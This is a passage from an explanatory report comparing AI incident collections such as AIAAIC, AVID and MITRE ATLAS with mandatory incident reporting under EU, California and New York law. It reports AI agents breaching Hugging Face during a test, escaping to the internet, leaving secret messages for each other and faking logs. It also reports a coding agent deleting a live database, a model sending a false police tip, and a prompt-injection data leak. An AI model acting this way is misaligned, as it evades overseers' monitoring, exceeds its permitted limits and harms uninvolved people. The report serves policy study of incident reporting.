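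Agents account for much of the new material. An attacker who fools an agent may get it to send an email, run code or hand over a password, rather than just produce a wrong label as an image classifier would. In September 2025, MITRE added techniques for corrupting an agent's memory and changing its settings. Over the whole phase, Secure AI contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them on agents and language models.

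### The AI Incident Sharing scheme

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 to collect reports that organisations would not make public. The announcement covers "attacks or accidents" involving AI systems, and Sundar's 2025 plan refers to "attacks and failures". The hospital with the faulty update could therefore report its case to the scheme, although the case could not enter the public matrix.

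Anyone can submit a report through a website. MITRE asks about the affected AI components, the system and its users, any attacker, and how the organisation detected the problem. It records the answers in STIX, a standard format that security software can read. The form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. Liaghati told IT Brew, in *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), that MITRE had deliberately limited the number of required fields.

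Organisations share reports under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE stores them in a protected database. MITRE removes identifying and sensitive details before passing the information to a "trusted community" of recipients, but its launch announcement does not specify which details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that MITRE's form does not allow reporters to remain anonymous and provides no route to public disclosure.

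Submitting a report does not guarantee access to other people's reports. IT Brew wrote that organisations receive membership of the community in exchange for a report, but in its announcement MITRE promises only to consider them for membership.

MITRE compares the scheme to two others it operates, CVE and the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which pools safety data to identify hazards in aviation. ASIAS is the closer model, because CVE is a public list whose entries anyone can look up and dispute, as people did over Ray's missing check.

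There appears to be no published figure for the number of reports the scheme has received, organisations that belong to it or accidents it covers. Liaghati and Baker counted more than 150 organisations "engaged in ATLAS" in 2024, but that figure is for ATLAS as a whole. Faster incident sharing was one of four aims in the Center's 2025 plan for AI security. The 2026 plan, described in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026), does not name the scheme, although it still promises "rapid exchange of new threat information". MITRE may have given the scheme a lower priority, or it may see it as routine work that no longer needs a place in a research plan.

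### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

A company that suffers an attack may hold evidence that no journalist sees, but publishing it could embarrass the company or help future attackers. Liaghati argues that anonymising reports lets organisations share what they know without worrying about their reputations.

Violet Turri, who co-wrote the first systematic comparison of incident collections, also favours confidential submission. Turri recommends it along with a federal database and mandatory disclosure, according to the talk summary in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme for a workshop that May. Turri evidently does not expect voluntary reports to be enough.

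Companies may also have legal reasons not to share reports. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists antitrust law, liability and contracts among the barriers to sharing. A company might worry that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit, or that regulators will object to competitors exchanging information. MITRE's data-sharing agreement can limit what MITRE does with a report, but it probably cannot remove these risks. The agenda suggests research on "safe-harbor" rules to protect those who share in good faith.

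Anonymity is also hard to preserve in unusual cases. Removing the names from the Shanghai case would achieve little if the record still mentioned a tax authority's facial recognition system. If MITRE removed that detail as well, other tax authorities might not realise the warning applied to them.

The main drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders cannot check the reports. The doubtful $77 million figure came to light because the case study is public and anyone can compare it with the prosecutors' account. If the figure had been in the protected database, only MITRE and its chosen recipients could have questioned it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether reports come mainly from the banks and technology companies that dominate Secure AI, or whether submitters leave out the details that reflect worst on them.

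This matters most for accidents, because ATLAS has nowhere to publish them. MITRE could turn a confidential report of an attack into a public case study if the victim agreed. Unless the press or a court learns of the hospital's misread scans, AIAAIC is unlikely to record them either, and the patients may never find out that the model was at fault.

MITRE could reduce this drawback by publishing totals, such as the number of attacks and accidents reported in each sector. Liaghati and Baker showed a design for a dashboard of such totals in 2024, though they labelled it "notional" and intended it for the sharing community. Public totals would at least show whether organisations use the scheme, even if outsiders could not verify individual reports.

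## Could the collections feed into official reporting, or replace it?

All three collections depend on people choosing to report. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents to a public authority. The collections could help those authorities, but their records overlap very little with what those companies must report.

### What the laws require

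Mengesha and colleagues describe two reporting routes in the EU AI Act. Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report them to the EU AI Office. These duties take effect in stages. The Act does not require anyone to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard.

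California's SB 53 covers far fewer companies. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines developers and incidents as California does.

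| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | The Act requires no publication |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | No individual reports; anonymised totals go to the legislature and governor each year from January 2027 |
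| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | No individual reports; anonymised totals go to the governor and legislative leaders each year from January 2028 |

The two state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
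- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
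- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only deception can trigger the duty before anyone is harmed, so most near misses fall outside both laws.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

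Few of the records described so far would meet the states' threshold. The smog from xAI's turbines and the missing permission check in Lunary clearly don't. ShadowRay may have cost about $1 billion, but human attackers carried it out, and the definition of catastrophic risk requires a frontier model to have been involved in one of the listed ways.

### Routes from the collections to regulators

Members of the public can nevertheless report incidents to the state authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal for confidential reports, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which an AIAAIC editor could presumably use. But the office must review developers' reports and may ignore all others. New York's bill has the same rule.

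The official reports may also be thinner than the voluntary ones. California's mechanism must ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The forms that Longpre and colleagues examined in July 2025 ask for more:

| | AIAAIC | AVID | MITRE (AI Incident Sharing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 9 | 6 | 15 |
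| Total fields | 10 | 13–19 | 53 |
| Kinds of information requested | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| Allows anonymous reports | No | No | No |
| Shares reports with other organisations | No | No | Yes |
| Offers a route to publication | Yes | Yes | No |

A regulator can read what AIAAIC and AVID publish, but neither has a process for alerting regulators to a new case. MITRE passes reports on, but only to recipients it chooses. Anonymity is uncommon, as only three of the 12 systems in the survey offered it.

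Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this fragmentation. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes chatbots from three companies help with a burglary. Normally the researcher would have to find each company's form and fill it in separately. With FLARE-AI, one report goes through these steps:

1. The researcher answers three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool blocks the report and refers the researcher to specialised authorities.
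2. The answers determine which questions follow. This report is about a possible misuse that has not yet caused harm, so the form asks about attackers but not about victims. Six fields are compulsory, and the full form has up to 30.
3. The tool produces a file that other software can read. Because the file names the affected models, the tool can suggest their developers as recipients, along with security coordinators and databases such as AVID.
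4. The researcher chooses among them, and the tool sends the report automatically. Alternatively, the researcher can download it and send it privately, without the tool storing a copy.

The design takes its harm categories from AIAAIC's taxonomy, and its reports can be converted to AVID's format. The 49 experts consulted included three people from AVID and its parent organisation and one from MITRE, though the list names nobody from AIAAIC. Nathan Butters, an ARVA director, is also a co-author.

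FLARE-AI does not yet connect the collections to regulators. Longpre and colleagues call it a tool for coordination rather than compliance, because it does not format reports for bodies such as the EU AI Office. They note that some recipients forward reports to authorities through their own channels. They leave for future research whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

A voluntary report could still affect a legal duty indirectly. New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a FLARE-AI report gave a company those facts, the period would arguably begin, and a public AVID entry would make it harder for the company to say it did not know.

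Some companies may see this as a reason to avoid voluntary channels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety information from formal notification to an authority. In its slides for a US government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warns against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties, though it has an obvious interest in that position.

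Experience in aviation suggests that extra sources are useful even where official reporting works well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% already filed by others. AIAAIC could similarly add a victim's account to a developer's technical one, provided that the regulator could match the two.

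### Why they could not replace it

None of the collections can compel a company to report incidents, hand over its logs or fix a system. Wei and Heim conclude that independent databases, including AIAAIC and AVID, lack support from the organisations involved. They reviewed nine safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

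Voluntary collections may also be short-lived. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US federal reporting hub, estimated to cost $10–25 million a year, partly because existing databases depend on their organisations' continued support. That concern was about the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, but it applies at least as well to AIAAIC, which relies partly on volunteers.

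Selection bias is a problem even if the collections survive. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and incident databases, for events involving AI agents, and had 487 records after merging duplicates. It counted harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. That included a coding agent's deletion of a live database on the programming platform Replit, but not a demonstration that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

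| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Across the whole registry, 38% of records involve realised harm. The share would have been 89% if Kumar and colleagues had left out the disclosures and demonstrations, and 2% if they had kept only those. None of these percentages measures how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

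Definitions explain part of the pattern, because researchers usually disclose a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, and their second reviewer could see the original labels. But labelling errors would have to be very common to explain a gap between 1% and 84%.

AIAAIC, AVID and ATLAS cover different parts of this table. AIAAIC's press reports mostly concern events that have already upset somebody, while AVID's scans find weaknesses that may never hurt anyone. ATLAS leaves out failures that involve no attacker, which are the most consistently harmful in the registry. If a regulator combined the three, the apparent rate of harm would depend mainly on which collection had added the most records that month.

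Individual sources can also have a large effect. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved realised harm. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raised the share to 40%. The largest source was an independent research site, so one productive researcher can change how harmful a whole technology appears in the records.

### What official reporting misses

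Legal duties to report incidents do not remove selection bias. Kumar and colleagues cite a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that reporting laws skew its contents. An AI law with a reporting threshold of 50 casualties would skew incident records much further. An authority that relied only on reports under such a law might see no incidents for years while thousands of people lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm.

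The laws also depend on what developers can observe. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that the developer of an openly available model often cannot see what happens after someone else installs it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. This one could also adapt its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the victims and their security firms would probably know before the model's developer did.

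Even a developer running its own tests may not notice a failure for months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the two months before discovery. The police could have reported the tip earlier if they had known that an AI wrote it.

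Outside collections can record such cases without waiting for them to meet a legal threshold, and anyone can read the entries. But somebody has to disclose the facts first, so AIAAIC could not have listed the false tip in August either.

### The Hugging Face breach

Both official reporting and the collections had weaknesses when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. During an internal test, the agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet. According to an investigation by METR, a research non-profit, reported by the news site Mission Local, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

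GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The injury and catastrophe triggers clearly did not apply, but the deception trigger is harder to rule out, because faking logs is a way to defeat a developer's monitoring. The officials' view may have depended on whether the test counted as one designed to provoke such behaviour, or on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

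Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if the governor had signed it. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for strengthening SB 53.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public learned about this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies the agents had breached.

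The collections would have depended on the same disclosures. Once the breach was public, it easily fitted AIAAIC's criteria. AVID could accept a report on the software flaw, but that report would omit most of what made the case important. It is less clear whether the breach suits ATLAS, whose case studies normally have a human attacker with a goal. A good public record would help other developers, but it could not have produced METR's findings, which required OpenAI's cooperation.

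### Proposals and federal steps in 2026

GovAI wants laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would bring in cases like the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source. Serious cases would lead to independent investigations, and developers would have to plan fixes that someone else checks. GovAI's brief also recommends trying safe harbor arrangements for companies that report early and candidly.

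These changes would make official reports much more detailed than anything in the collections, but only for the most advanced models. Matias and Zhang object to that restriction, arguing that an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and its setting are better guides to risk than the computing power used to train the model. They would extend reporting to all the companies that supply and deploy a system, and build infrastructure that makes reporting easier, as FLARE-AI tries to do. Of the three collections, AIAAIC comes closest to this scope.

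Their plan would also produce far more reports, which makes common standards more important. Matias and Zhang note that none exist yet for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They warn that some models have an incentive to mislead investigators, so even a thorough report may rest on false evidence.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a May NIST workshop, Turri (2026) proposed a register that would record each AI system's purpose, inputs, techniques and responsible parties before any incident occurs. Investigators could trace a system's history if the register were linked to the federal incident database that Turri also recommends. AIAAIC entries that name the system could be linked to the register too. The register would show how many systems exist but not how often people use them, so it would only partly solve the problem of turning incident counts into rates.

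In October the US government began to build its own reporting process. According to Hoefer, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to do so. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. These include tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis, and channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

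The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the primary cause, so the definition excludes most of what ATLAS records. MITRE's confidential sharing scheme, which accepts accidents, fits the new federal channels better than its public matrix does.

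Under all of these proposals, companies may still be reluctant to report candidly, because official reports could also become evidence against them, as Hoefer points out. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, and suggest that separate systems may be necessary. New York's bill combines the two aims, since the office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the attorney general. A company worried about prosecution might therefore give the state only the short description the law requires, and share the details only with a confidential scheme such as MITRE's, if at all.
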